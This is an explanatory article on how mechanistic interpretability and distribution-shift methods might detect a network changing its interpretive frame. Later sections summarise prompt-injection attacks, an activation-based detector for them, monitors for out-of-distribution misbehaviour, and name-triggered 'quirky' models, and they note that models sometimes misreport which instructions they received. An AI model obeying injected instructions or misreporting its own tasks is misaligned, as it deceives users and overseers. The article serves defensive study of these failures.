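# Detecting paradigm shifts inside neural networks: what mechanistic interpretability can and cannot show

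## What would a paradigm shift inside a neural network be?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by changing them a little at a time until the network does well on examples. The people who run the procedure usually do not know how the finished network gets its results. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out by studying the network's internal workings. One hard problem for them is detecting, from those workings, when a network has begun to interpret its inputs through a different set of assumptions.

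The word "planet" changed meaning between Ptolemy's astronomy and Copernicus's. For Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, a planet was a wandering star, one that moved relative to the fixed stars. The Sun and the Moon therefore counted as planets, and the Earth did not. Copernicus's planets are bodies that circle the Sun, which includes the Earth but excludes the Sun and Moon. If a language model (a network that predicts and produces text) switched from Ptolemy's way of handling questions about the sky to Copernicus's, it would change its answer to "Is the Earth a planet?" and its count of the planets. It would also explain differently why Mars sometimes appears to move backwards, treating this as an effect of watching from a moving Earth rather than a real loop in Mars's path.

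Smaller changes can look like a paradigm shift from outside. If a user corrects the model about how many moons Mars has, one answer changes and the others can stay the same. If the conversation turns from astronomy to cooking, a great deal changes inside the network, but the model still treats the Earth as a planet. A request for a more cheerful explanation changes the tone. Role-play is harder to classify, because a model playing a medieval astronomer will give Ptolemaic answers, and the text alone does not show whether anything other than the role has changed.

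### Kuhn's idea and where it fits badly

The phrase "paradigm shift" comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. According to Wray's *Thomas Kuhn, The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn held that scientists in a mature field share a framework and spend most of their time solving puzzles within it. When results that conflict with the framework, which Kuhn called anomalies, become pressing, scientists lose confidence in the framework, and the community eventually accepts a rival that handles the anomalies better. Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely. Sometimes he meant a model solution that others copy, such as Kepler's treatment of the orbit of Mars, sometimes a theory, and sometimes all the theory, values and goals behind a scientist's daily work. He later described revolutions as changes in the vocabulary of kinds, such as "planet".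 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, this view holds that the meanings of a field's terms are connected, so changing one term alters related ones, and the old classification does not translate into the new.

Kuhn's later version carries over to neural networks best, because it concerns the organisation of categories, but much of the rest does not. Kuhn's revolutions happen to communities, whose members resist, argue and finally rewrite the textbooks. A network has no such community, and training alters its weights whether or not the old scheme has run into anything like a crisis. The change is also less lasting. A language model may give a Ptolemaic reading in one conversation and a Copernican one in the next, because each new conversation begins with the model in the same state, as *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein,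 2024) points out. This is closer to seeing the same drawing first as a duck and then as a rabbit, which Kuhn used as a comparison for scientific revolutions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Kuhn was unsure whether the drawing was more than an analogy.

The philosopher Paul Churchland connected theories and networks more directly. In his account, as Isaac (2014) explains in *Review of Paul M. Churchland, Plato's Camera*, the units in one layer of a network define a space with one dimension per unit, training divides that space into regions, and a concept is one of those regions. One of Churchland's favourite examples is a network trained only to reproduce pictures of faces. Its middle layer nonetheless put male and female faces in separate regions and grouped pictures of the same person together. Churchland distinguishes slowly reshaping such a map of concepts, by changing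 the network's connections, from redeploying an existing map on a new subject. An example of redeployment, cited in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Plato's Camera*, is Newton's thought that the force pulling apples to the ground might also explain the Moon's orbit. Matthew Brown argues in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* (2026), on the American Philosophical Association's blog, that the framework applies to today's language models with only its fine details changed.

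Churchland's picture is useful, but it does not include a way to measure a paradigm shift. Isaac objects that Churchland gives too little attention to the problem of deciding when two high-dimensional spaces have the same structure, especially when they have different numbers of dimensions. Two checkpoints of one network have the same number of dimensions, which removes part of the problem. Researchers still have to decide how much a map must be rearranged before it counts as a new map rather than a stretched version of the old one.

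### A working definition

Interpretability research has no agreed definition of a paradigm shift in a network, or of some more basic concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, a 2024 review, calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive", and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the field shares no formal definition of a "mechanistic description".

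Several neighbouring terms do have definitions. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated belief or its behaviour once context has built up. If *x* is a question, *y* an answer and *c* the accumulated context, the shift in stated belief is

p(y | x, ∅) → p(y | x, c),

that is, the probabilities of the possible answers with no context beforehand, compared with the probabilities after *c*. Anyone can measure this without opening the model. But one changed answer is enough to qualify, and the definition is silent about the inside. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for something broader. A prompt of 171 words, built around ideas such as mindfulness and non-duality, moved more than half of the positions on a worldview survey, and the largest shifts ran in the direction of the prompt. The breadth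 is impressive, though the evidence is again survey answers and behaviour, which a change of role could also produce. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) does concern the inside: it pictures training as a path through a graph of learned algorithms. It has nothing to offer on a change that happens while a finished model reads a page.

The following definitions apply to all these settings. An *interpretive frame* is the set of assumptions and categories that shape how a network interprets many inputs. A *change of frame*, the network's analogue of a paradigm shift, is the replacement of one interpretive frame by another. The change need not be sudden, the new frame need not be better than the old, and the network need not have beliefs in the human sense.

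### Where the change can happen

Modern language models are transformers, which process text in tokens (words or pieces of words). In an example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model receives the text "New Orleans is in". It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small conventional network then processes each token's list separately. The model uses the last token's final list to compute probabilities for the next token, and "Louisiana" should get a high probability.

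A neural network computes with weights and activations. The weights change in pre-training, when the model learns to predict large amounts of text, and again in fine-tuning, when developers adjust it towards the behaviour they want, but they stay fixed while the model processes a text. The activations are the lists of numbers the network computes at each layer for each piece of input, so they are new for every text. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this to an old distinction in the philosophy of mind between standing attitudes and active judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. A network would hold a standing attitude of that kind in its weights, and a currently active judgment in its activations.

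A change of frame could occur in a network's weights or in its activations. A change in the weights would outlast any single text, and researchers would look for it by comparing checkpoints, the copies of a network saved at different points in training. Abrupt changes during training are the obvious candidates. A change in the activations would last only as long as the context that produced it, and researchers would look for it by comparing the activations at one token with those at a later one, for example before and after a shift within a conversation.

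### The tools

In a transformer, the activations that matter most are often in the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In the New Orleans example, the vector at the word "in" starts out encoding little more than that word, and the layers gradually add the information the model needs to predict "Louisiana". Chalmers puts the vector's length at somewhere over 10,000 numbers in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model. Researchers usually model a *feature*, a property represented inside the network, as a direction in the space of these vectors.

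A *linear probe* is a simple classifier or regression that learns to read a chosen property from activations. In the standard example, researchers trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained probes to tell from its activations whether, say, a black tile stood on square e4. The probes succeeded, which shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a probe can succeed on activations with no causal connection to the output. A probe also needs labelled examples, so someone must choose the property first.

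A *sparse autoencoder* is a second, small network that learns, without labels, to rewrite activations as a few active features drawn from a large dictionary. The largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million entries, of which only about a hundred were active at a time. One entry responded to text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, though other bridges could also activate it. When Claude itself was used to interpret the entries, just under half seemed interpretable. The rewriting also loses information. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million entries, it predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

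A *circuit* is a connected set of components or features that together carry out an identifiable computation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a small example. Given "ABABA", a language model predicts "B" because certain attention components locate an earlier "A" and others pick up the token that followed it. Circuits explain more than single features do, but most known circuits cover simple tasks that researchers picked because they were easy to define. A circuit that matches the network's average performance on a task may also match the network poorly on a particular input.

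Two further methods intervene on the network. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run to test whether that activation causes a behaviour. For example, a researcher runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves the activations, and inserts them one at a time while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", the inserted activation contributes to the difference. As Sharkey and colleagues note, the method cannot detect what the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. This is a serious limitation for studying frames. Patching between two prompts that are both based on the Copernican scheme will never reveal it, so the researcher needs a pair that differs in frame and in little else.

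*Steering* adds a vector to the activations to change behaviour. When researchers amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge.

### Five tests

Herrmann and Levinstein addressed a related problem, which is what an internal state must do to count as belief-like. They proposed four requirements that a state can meet by degrees (accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use), and drew on evidence that relying on a single criterion misleads researchers. Evidence for a change of frame also needs to be judged by several criteria that can be met by degrees, but these must be designed to test for change.

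*Breadth* is the test of whether many related representations change together. Chalmers recounts an experiment that shows why this test is needed. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then also advised visitors to fly to Rome, which suggests that the edit affected more than one sentence. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower", so the edit had spread to only some related outputs. In the planet case, the representations of the Earth, the Sun, the Moon and the motion of Mars should all change.

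To establish *timing*, researchers must identify the training step or token at which the change occurs. Comparing the first and last checkpoints shows that something changed, but not when or whether it changed in a single event. If a passage switches to a Copernican view in its fourth sentence, the signal should appear in that sentence, not in the second.

*Content* concerns which frame replaced which. A large jump in the activations cannot show this, and even a list of active features may not. Chalmers observes that a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, the concepts *Earth*, *Sun* and *centre* are active in both Earth-centred and Sun-centred astronomy, and the difference lies in how they combine. The labels people give to features can also be unreliable. In one study of the language model BERT,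 annotators gave the same directions very different meanings depending on which collection of texts the examples came from.

The test of *cause* is whether intervening on the signal changes the network's behaviour. The Othello work passes a version of this test. When researchers changed the activations from "black tile on e4" to "white tile on e4", the network made moves that suited the altered board. Without such an intervention, an internal state that matches the world may still have no effect on behaviour. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that different models can have similar internal geometries without being sensitive to the same property of their input. The test is harder for a frame than for a tile, because one intervention should shift the model's answers across the whole subject, including answers to questions the researchers did not use to find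 the signal.

The last requirement is *specificity*, which means the signal should not appear when only topic, style or role changes. Testing this requires control texts, such as Copernican astronomy in verse or a modern historian's summary of Ptolemy. Role will be the hardest to rule out. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that what a model represents as factual early in a conversation may be represented as nonfactual later. The paper leaves open whether this is a fundamental change in the model's representations or reflects the role the model is playing.

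A result can pass some of these tests and fail others. A probe may track two known frames token by token even though the network does not use the information the probe detects, and a steering vector may change behaviour strongly because it changes everything, including style.

### Recognising a frame and discovering one

The planet example is an easy case because the researcher knows both astronomies in advance. She can write texts in each, train a probe to separate them and watch for the switch. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as finding "network components for given roles", and contrast it with reverse engineering, which starts from the components and tries to work out what they do. Only reverse engineering could find a frame nobody had thought of. Chalmers treats the same contrast as a matter of open-endedness, since probes and patching can log only propositions specified beforehand.

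Networks can learn schemes that researchers did not anticipate. A small transformer trained to do modular addition (arithmetic that wraps round, like hours on a clock) learned to use a Fourier transform, a technique that breaks signals into waves. Researchers worked this out only in retrospect. A probe for the carrying of digits, the method people learn at school, would not have revealed it.

Sparse autoencoders are the more likely tool for discovery, since nobody chooses their features in advance. But the dictionary of features they learn depends on their training data. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on general pre-training text had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-formatted text did. A dictionary built before a change of frame may therefore lack features for the new one. A more modest option is to flag internal activity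 that looks unlike what came before, without trying to identify the new frame. This method could detect a frame no one had imagined, but it would fail the test of content, and an unfamiliar topic might trigger it just as easily.

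## How is distribution shift detected from a network's internal activity?

The idea of flagging network activity that differs from earlier activity is older than mechanistic interpretability. Engineers who run trained networks need a warning when incoming data stop resembling the training data, a difference called *distribution shift*. Many of their methods detect this shift from the network's activations without interpreting them.

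### What activations cannot show

Suppose each input *x* has a correct output *y*. The probability of meeting a particular pair splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x).

*Covariate shift* is a change in the first factor. The inputs change but their relation to the correct outputs does not, as when an astronomy model built for university students starts getting questions from children. *Concept drift* is a change in the second factor, so the correct output for the same input changes. For example, the correct answer to "Is Pluto a planet?" went from yes to no in August 2006, when the International Astronomical Union reclassified Pluto as a dwarf planet.

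Pure concept drift, in which p(y | x) changes but p(x) does not, can't be detected from activations. When the weights are fixed, the activation at any layer is a function of the input alone, h = f(x), so if the distribution of inputs doesn't change, neither does the distribution of activations. A model trained in 2005 and asked whether Pluto is a planet would produce the same activations in 2007 as in 2005, although its answer would have become wrong.

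Finding this out requires evidence about errors, so *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tracks a model's expected loss, a measure of how wrong its outputs are, and compares it with the loss under normal conditions. Real cases are usually mixed. After the Pluto decision, for example, people also began asking new questions about Pluto, and those would alter the activations. Even then, a shift in the observed features does not by itself identify which underlying mechanism changed, as *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out.

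The same argument applies to frames. A scientific revolution affects a fixed network's internal activity only if it changes the text the network is given. If a fixed network changes frame partway through a conversation, something in the context must have caused the change. Models can adapt to a new rule when the examples in their context follow it (a later section covers this), but then the input has changed too.

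### Distance from normal activity

One way to decide whether an activation is unusual is to measure how far it lies from the activations that normal inputs produce. Ordinary distance is a poor measure, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. The *Mahalanobis distance* corrects for this:

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)],

where μ is the mean of the normal activations and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how they vary together. Take a network with only two units, a mean of (0, 0), variances of 4 and 0.25, and no correlation. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at an ordinary distance of 2 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4. The second point is far more suspicious, because normal activity hardly moves in that direction.

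Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) applied this to image classifiers in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They used a separate mean for each class and scored each picture by its distance from the nearest mean. In one test, they trained a network on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then showed it house numbers. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal pictures, the plain distance rejected 54.5% of the house numbers, compared with 32.5% for a baseline that used only the network's confidence in its answer. The rate rose to 96.4% when they also adjusted each picture slightly towards its nearest class and used a weighted combination of scores from many layers.

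This is still a standard method, and recent work has mostly explained why it fails on some networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced much of the failure to the length of the activation vectors. The formula suits activations that follow a bell-shaped distribution, in which lengths vary little. In several strong image models, lengths vary widely and short vectors get low scores regardless of the image's content, which explains why plain black images often pass as normal. Rescaling every vector to length one before computing the distance consistently improved detection across 44 models.

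Rescaling cannot help if the network never learned the relevant distinction. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs from its activations. The Mahalanobis distance achieved an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unusual example gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. Training did not require the network to distinguish cats from dogs, and the two overlapped in its activations. A new frame could go undetected in the same way if a model handled it with features it already used for the old one.

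Language adds further problems. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes a failure caused by averaging the vectors of all the tokens in a text, since normal and unusual texts can have the same average. Text length can also mislead detectors. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) tested this with a small language model and several detectors. One detector separated spam from ordinary messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when he compared only messages of similar length, so most of its apparent success had come from length. On hate speech, a distance score had an AUROC of 0.444, worse than chance, although a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. The centre of the hateful messages was farther from the normal mean, but they formed a tighter cluster than the normal messages, so many of them lay closer to that mean than normal messages did.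 This is discouraging for detecting frames, because a coherent new way of reading texts might also produce a tight cluster.

Versions of this distance have been applied to current language models. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) applies one to the change in the residual stream from each layer to the next, and reports that the most informative anomalies appear in dimensions with little normal variation, like the point (0, 2) above. The gains in safety monitoring are modest so far. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained guard models, which classify conversations as safe or unsafe, and tested them on seven kinds of misbehaviour missing from their training data. The guard models caught 39% of the bad conversations on average.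 Adding a Mahalanobis detector and a detector of improbable text raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a guard model twenty times the size. Their benchmark also includes harmless conversations translated into Swahili, because these are unusual too, and a detector that measures only unusualness cannot identify them as harmless.

### Comparing batches

A single odd activation may be chance. A *two-sample test* asks whether two whole sets of examples could have come from the same distribution, and Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied how to run such tests on what a network has learned. Raw images have too many dimensions for the tests to work well, so they first passed both sets through a network or another method that reduces each image to a short list of numbers. They then compared the two sets one number at a time with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

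Z = max over z of |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|,

where F_p(z) is the share of the old examples with a value of at most *z*, and F_q(z) is the same share for the new ones. Running many tests invites false alarms, so the threshold has to be stricter. With 32 numbers and an overall error rate of 5%, at least one test must give a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016.

The best short list of numbers was the output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier. Across a range of artificial shifts, detection accuracy rose from 0.19 with ten new examples to 0.79 with 10,000. Needing so many examples makes the method slow to detect a change of frame in a conversation, which provides one stream of text rather than thousands of independent examples. The method is better suited to comparing two checkpoints, because researchers can run as many texts as they like through both.

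The tests also detect differences that hardly matter. They found a shift between the training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although the split was supposedly random. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. Rabanser and colleagues found this shift harmless, using a check that requires correct labels for the examples that look most different. The tests could also miss a real shift, because many inputs map to the same representation, so the inputs can in principle shift without changing it.

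### Betting that something has changed

A 5% test repeated every day on unchanged data should give a false alarm about once every twenty days. Statisticians have worked on tests for continuous use since at least 1945, the date *WATCH* (2025) gives for Abraham Wald's sequential test. Much recent work treats the problem as a betting game. A bettor stakes imaginary money on the claim that the data have changed, and the game is designed so that no strategy makes money on average if they haven't. If the bettor makes a lot of money anyway, the data have probably changed.

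In the version by Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, the bettor uses past data to choose a function f_t that should be high after the suspected change and low before it. When the next observation X_t arrives, the return r_t is f_t(X_t) minus the average of f_t over a set of examples collected earlier. The wealth then becomes

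M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), starting from M_0 = 0,

where λ sets the size of the bet. The added 1 is fresh money at every step, in case the change is only now beginning. The alarm sounds when M_t reaches 1/α. If α is 0.001, the monitor should run for at least 1,000 observations on average before a false alarm. The proof holds in the limit of many earlier examples, though thirty were enough in the experiments.

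After every observation, the bettor may revise its guess about what has changed. In one variant, a language model proposes the guesses as yes-or-no questions. When this variant was tested on restaurant reviews in which the share mentioning ambiance jumped from 52% to 88%, it raised the alarm sooner than the other practical monitors. Its learned question was whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere. On clinical notes drafted by an AI system before and after a software update, monitors based on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) were faster, but the hospital's staff found the questions more useful because they indicated that doctors now had less need to restructure the drafts and cut redundant material.

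This method comes closest of those here to passing the test of content. Zhou and colleagues caution that the concepts it finds may correlate with the change rather than cause it. The concepts also describe the texts the model reads, so a monitor of this kind could detect that a conversation now mentions the Sun more often without showing whether the model had adopted a Sun-centred astronomy.

Gradual change is also a problem for betting monitors that rank each new score against all the scores so far. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) describes how scores from after the shift enter the comparison group and make later ones look typical. Other betting monitors track errors instead of inputs. The method in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) accumulates evidence from mismatches between forecasts and actual outcomes, so it could catch the Pluto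 case if somebody supplies the outcomes.

### A familiar answer for an unfamiliar reason

All of these methods can miss a model that gives a normal-looking answer to a normal-looking question but arrives at it in a new way. Paul Christiano introduced the problem of detecting such cases, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in 2022. Erik's *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* describes the aim as flagging outputs that an AI produces for "unusual reasons", without requiring a human to understand those reasons. An example would be a model that counted seven planets by Ptolemy's scheme when the right answer happened to be seven.

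The main experiments use "quirky" language models, which the research group EleutherAI created in 2023. According to EleutherAI's *mad research update*, these models learned to answer as accurately as possible when a prompt began with "Alice" and to follow an unreliable rule of thumb when it began with "Bob". The rule is sometimes right, so "Alice" and "Bob" prompts can produce the same answer.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the task harder by using sixteen Alice-like and sixteen Bob-like names, because a detector could succeed in the original version just by checking whether the name Alice was missing. They fitted each detector to activations from easy questions with a few Alice-like names, then tested it on hard questions with new names of both kinds. Some detectors used Mahalanobis distance, and others compared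 each activation with its nearest neighbours. One counted sparse autoencoder features that had never been active on the easy questions. Others used a fast approximation of activation patching to estimate how much each part of the network affected the answer.

The detectors did well on arithmetic, with average AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models tested, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Results on other tasks were inconsistent. The average on questions about city populations was 0.909 for Mistral and 0.494 for Llama, and the average on judging a text's sentiment was close to chance for both. Llama never properly learned the quirk of behaving differently for Bob on several tasks, which explains some of the failures, but the detectors also failed on sentiment, where the quirk was strong.

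Detection did not depend on the answers being different, which is the most relevant result for changes of frame. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.828 on questions where Alice and Bob agreed and 0.790 where they disagreed, so the activations held information that the answers lacked. It is less clear that this information concerned the *reason* for the answer. Detection got worse on most tasks when more names were used, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the names. The detectors used with more names may still respond to how the model sorts names into Alice-like and Bob-like, which is closer to recognising a role than to detecting a method of reasoning.

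More mechanistic detectors have not solved this. The sparse autoencoder detector's scores correlated at 0.99 with those of the plain Mahalanobis detector, so the two separated examples in nearly the same way. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that no patching-based method consistently beat baselines that use only activations, though testing whole batches worked better than testing one example at a time. EleutherAI, which called its results "discouraging", reports in *mad research update 2* that the distance between the centres of the Alice and Bob activations predicted success, and that this distance was smaller in Llama.

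### Before and after new text

Detectors do much better when researchers know what kind of change to look for and can compare a model's internal activity with its activity a moment earlier. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, used this approach against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document to make a model that reads it obey them. For example, a model asked to summarize a web page may instead write code because the page tells it to. The researchers call such a departure from the user's request *task drift*.

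Their method records the activations at the last token twice, first when the model has read only the user's request and again when it has also read the document. The difference is

Δ = Act(request + document) − Act(request).

They trained a linear probe on these differences to separate clean documents from those with an inserted instruction, using a dataset of over 500,000 examples. The training instructions were harmless tasks and trivia questions, while the test set included malicious requests and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). At its best layer, the probe reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on all six models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. On a harder private collection, with long documents, several languages and subtler attacks, it scored 0.934 without retraining and 0.989 after retraining.

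The study also includes the kind of control needed to test specificity. Abdelnabi and colleagues put the same question into documents in two forms, as an instruction to answer it and as ordinary prose ("you may be wondering"). In one model, the probe barely separated the two forms in an early layer (0.577), but it scored 0.997 in a later one. A change of topic alone would not produce that result. A second detector, which measures distance from the original request, provides some evidence on timing. Its values began to rise at the inserted instruction and kept rising as the model processed more text.

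The signal is less reliable on less tidy material. Long injected passages gave a weaker signal than short ones, perhaps because they contrast less sharply with the surrounding text. When the researchers had a model summarise ordinary chat logs, which are full of requests addressed to other people, the average distance was 1.15, closer to the 1.57 of attacked documents than to the 0.55 of clean ones. It dropped to 0.54 once the prompt firmly told the model to ignore instructions in the logs. The researchers take this as a sign that the signal reflects which instructions the model is likely to follow, but that is doubtful because they also found that the distances were about the same whether or not the model carried out the injected task. They did not intervene on the signal to see whether behaviour would change, so its causal role is untested.

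A new task is also a smaller change than a new frame, but the same design could work for frames. Researchers could record the activations before and after a passage of Copernican astronomy and train a probe on the difference. Like any probe, it would need labelled examples, and it might stop working as the conversation went on, a problem discussed in a later section.

Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear whether their activations capture the meaning of the tasks or something more structural, such as where instructions appear in the text. Their probe classifies a document as clean or poisoned but does not identify the new task. They also asked the models which requests they were about to carry out. The models often replied with generalities, such as a promise to provide accurate information, and occasionally listed instructions that nobody had given.

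## Do circuits change abruptly while a network is trained?

The detectors in the previous section compare a network's responses to different inputs while its weights stay fixed. To study training, researchers instead run the same text through successive checkpoints, so any difference in the activations must come from changes in the weights. The best-known case is a small circuit that language models form early in pre-training.

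### Induction heads

Each attention layer of a transformer contains several *attention heads*, which work in parallel and move different information between tokens. An *induction head* continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, where "The Dursleys" appears several times. The model splits "Dursleys" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "leys".

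When the name first appears, a head in an early layer copies information about each token into the position after it, so the vector at "leys" records that the previous token was "urs". When the model reaches "urs" again, an induction head in a later layer uses that record to find the first "leys" and copies the token forward, which raises the probability of "leys" as the next token. The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including nonsense, so researchers look for induction heads by giving a model a random sequence followed by a copy of it. A head's *prefix-matching score* measures how strongly it attends from each token in the copy to the token that came next in the original sequence.

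Olsson and colleagues measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. At first, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, the gap grew to about 0.4, so the correct token typically got about 1.5 times as much probability late in a text as near the start. The gap then stayed at that level for the rest of training, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall training loss had a visible bump. They call this a phase change.

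The two events could have a common cause, such as the model learning to combine its layers in general. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility and describe two interventions that bear on it. An attention head decides where to attend by comparing a vector from the current token with a vector, called a key, from each earlier token. The researchers altered the network so that every key included some of the key before it:

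k′_j = σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_{j−1},

where training sets α and the function σ keeps the mixing weight between 0 and 1. This gives a one-layer model the information that the early head normally supplies. Ordinary one-layer models never form induction heads and never show the jump, but the altered ones did improve at using context, and deeper models improved earlier than before. In the second intervention, the researchers removed induction heads from small finished models. In those built only from attention layers, nearly all of the benefit from context disappeared. The evidence for large models is mostly correlational, with as few as 15 checkpoints per training run.

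The new circuit also makes some predictions worse. In the Harry Potter passage, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before "Mrs Potter" does. After the phase change, the model gave "Potter" a lower probability than before because it predicted "Dursley" again.

### Predicting when they form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that two training settings are enough to predict when induction heads appear. One is the batch size *B*, the number of texts the model processes before each update of its weights. The other is the context size *C*, the number of tokens in each text. The predicted number of training tokens is

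N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38.

With texts of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 46 million tokens (2,800 updates) for batches of 16 and about 407 million tokens (780 updates) for batches of 512. With larger batches, the change therefore comes after fewer updates but more tokens. The predictions correlated at 0.986 with the observed timing in models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

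Induction heads form only if the training text also contains enough repetition. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 small models on artificial text in which they controlled how often a token repeated and how reliably the same token followed it the second time. When 10% of tokens were repeats, induction heads formed if the following token also repeated at least 30% of the time, but not at 20% or less. Training on ordinary text cut into pieces of 16 tokens or fewer did not produce induction heads either.

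These results predict when a known circuit will form. Researchers could fit the formula only after discovering induction heads and devising a score for them, and it does not apply to circuits that nobody has described.

### Grokking

The Fourier-based method for modular addition, mentioned in the first section, comes from an experiment with a more puzzling jump. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump *grokking*.

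The finished network treats numbers as positions on a circle. It turns each input *a* into the sine and cosine of an angle w_k a, where w_k = 2πk/113 and *k* is a frequency. Calling the angles for the two inputs *x* and *y*, it then adds them with standard identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Finally it scores every candidate answer *c* by adding up cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over several frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. One frequency would not be enough, because wrong answers can score almost as high. For example, a number eight places from the right answer scores 0.998 at frequency 14, but it scores −0.99 at frequency 35, so its total is well below the right answer's. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Removing any one of these from the outputs made the loss much worse, while removing all other frequencies reduced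 the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues used these frequencies to calculate two *progress measures* at earlier checkpoints. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies are kept in the outputs, so it falls as the circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs when those five frequencies are removed. It rises as the network comes to depend on the circuit, because memorised answers do not rely on these frequencies.

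For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised. From then until epoch 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, so the circuit was forming before the network's behaviour changed. Test loss dropped suddenly only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network lost its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains the delay by the noise that memorisation adds to the outputs, which hides the general method until it is strong enough to compete. Weight decay continually shrinks the weights during training, which favours the more efficient circuit and removes the memorised answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the network never grokked.

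### Is the jump in the network or in the metric?

An improvement can look sudden because of how researchers score the model. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long and a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. The chance of a fully correct answer then rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that a pass mark makes this worse. In its example, a score grows smoothly with model size, but a test that reports only whether the score exceeds a threshold jumps from 0 to 1 at one point, although nothing in the model changes abruptly there.

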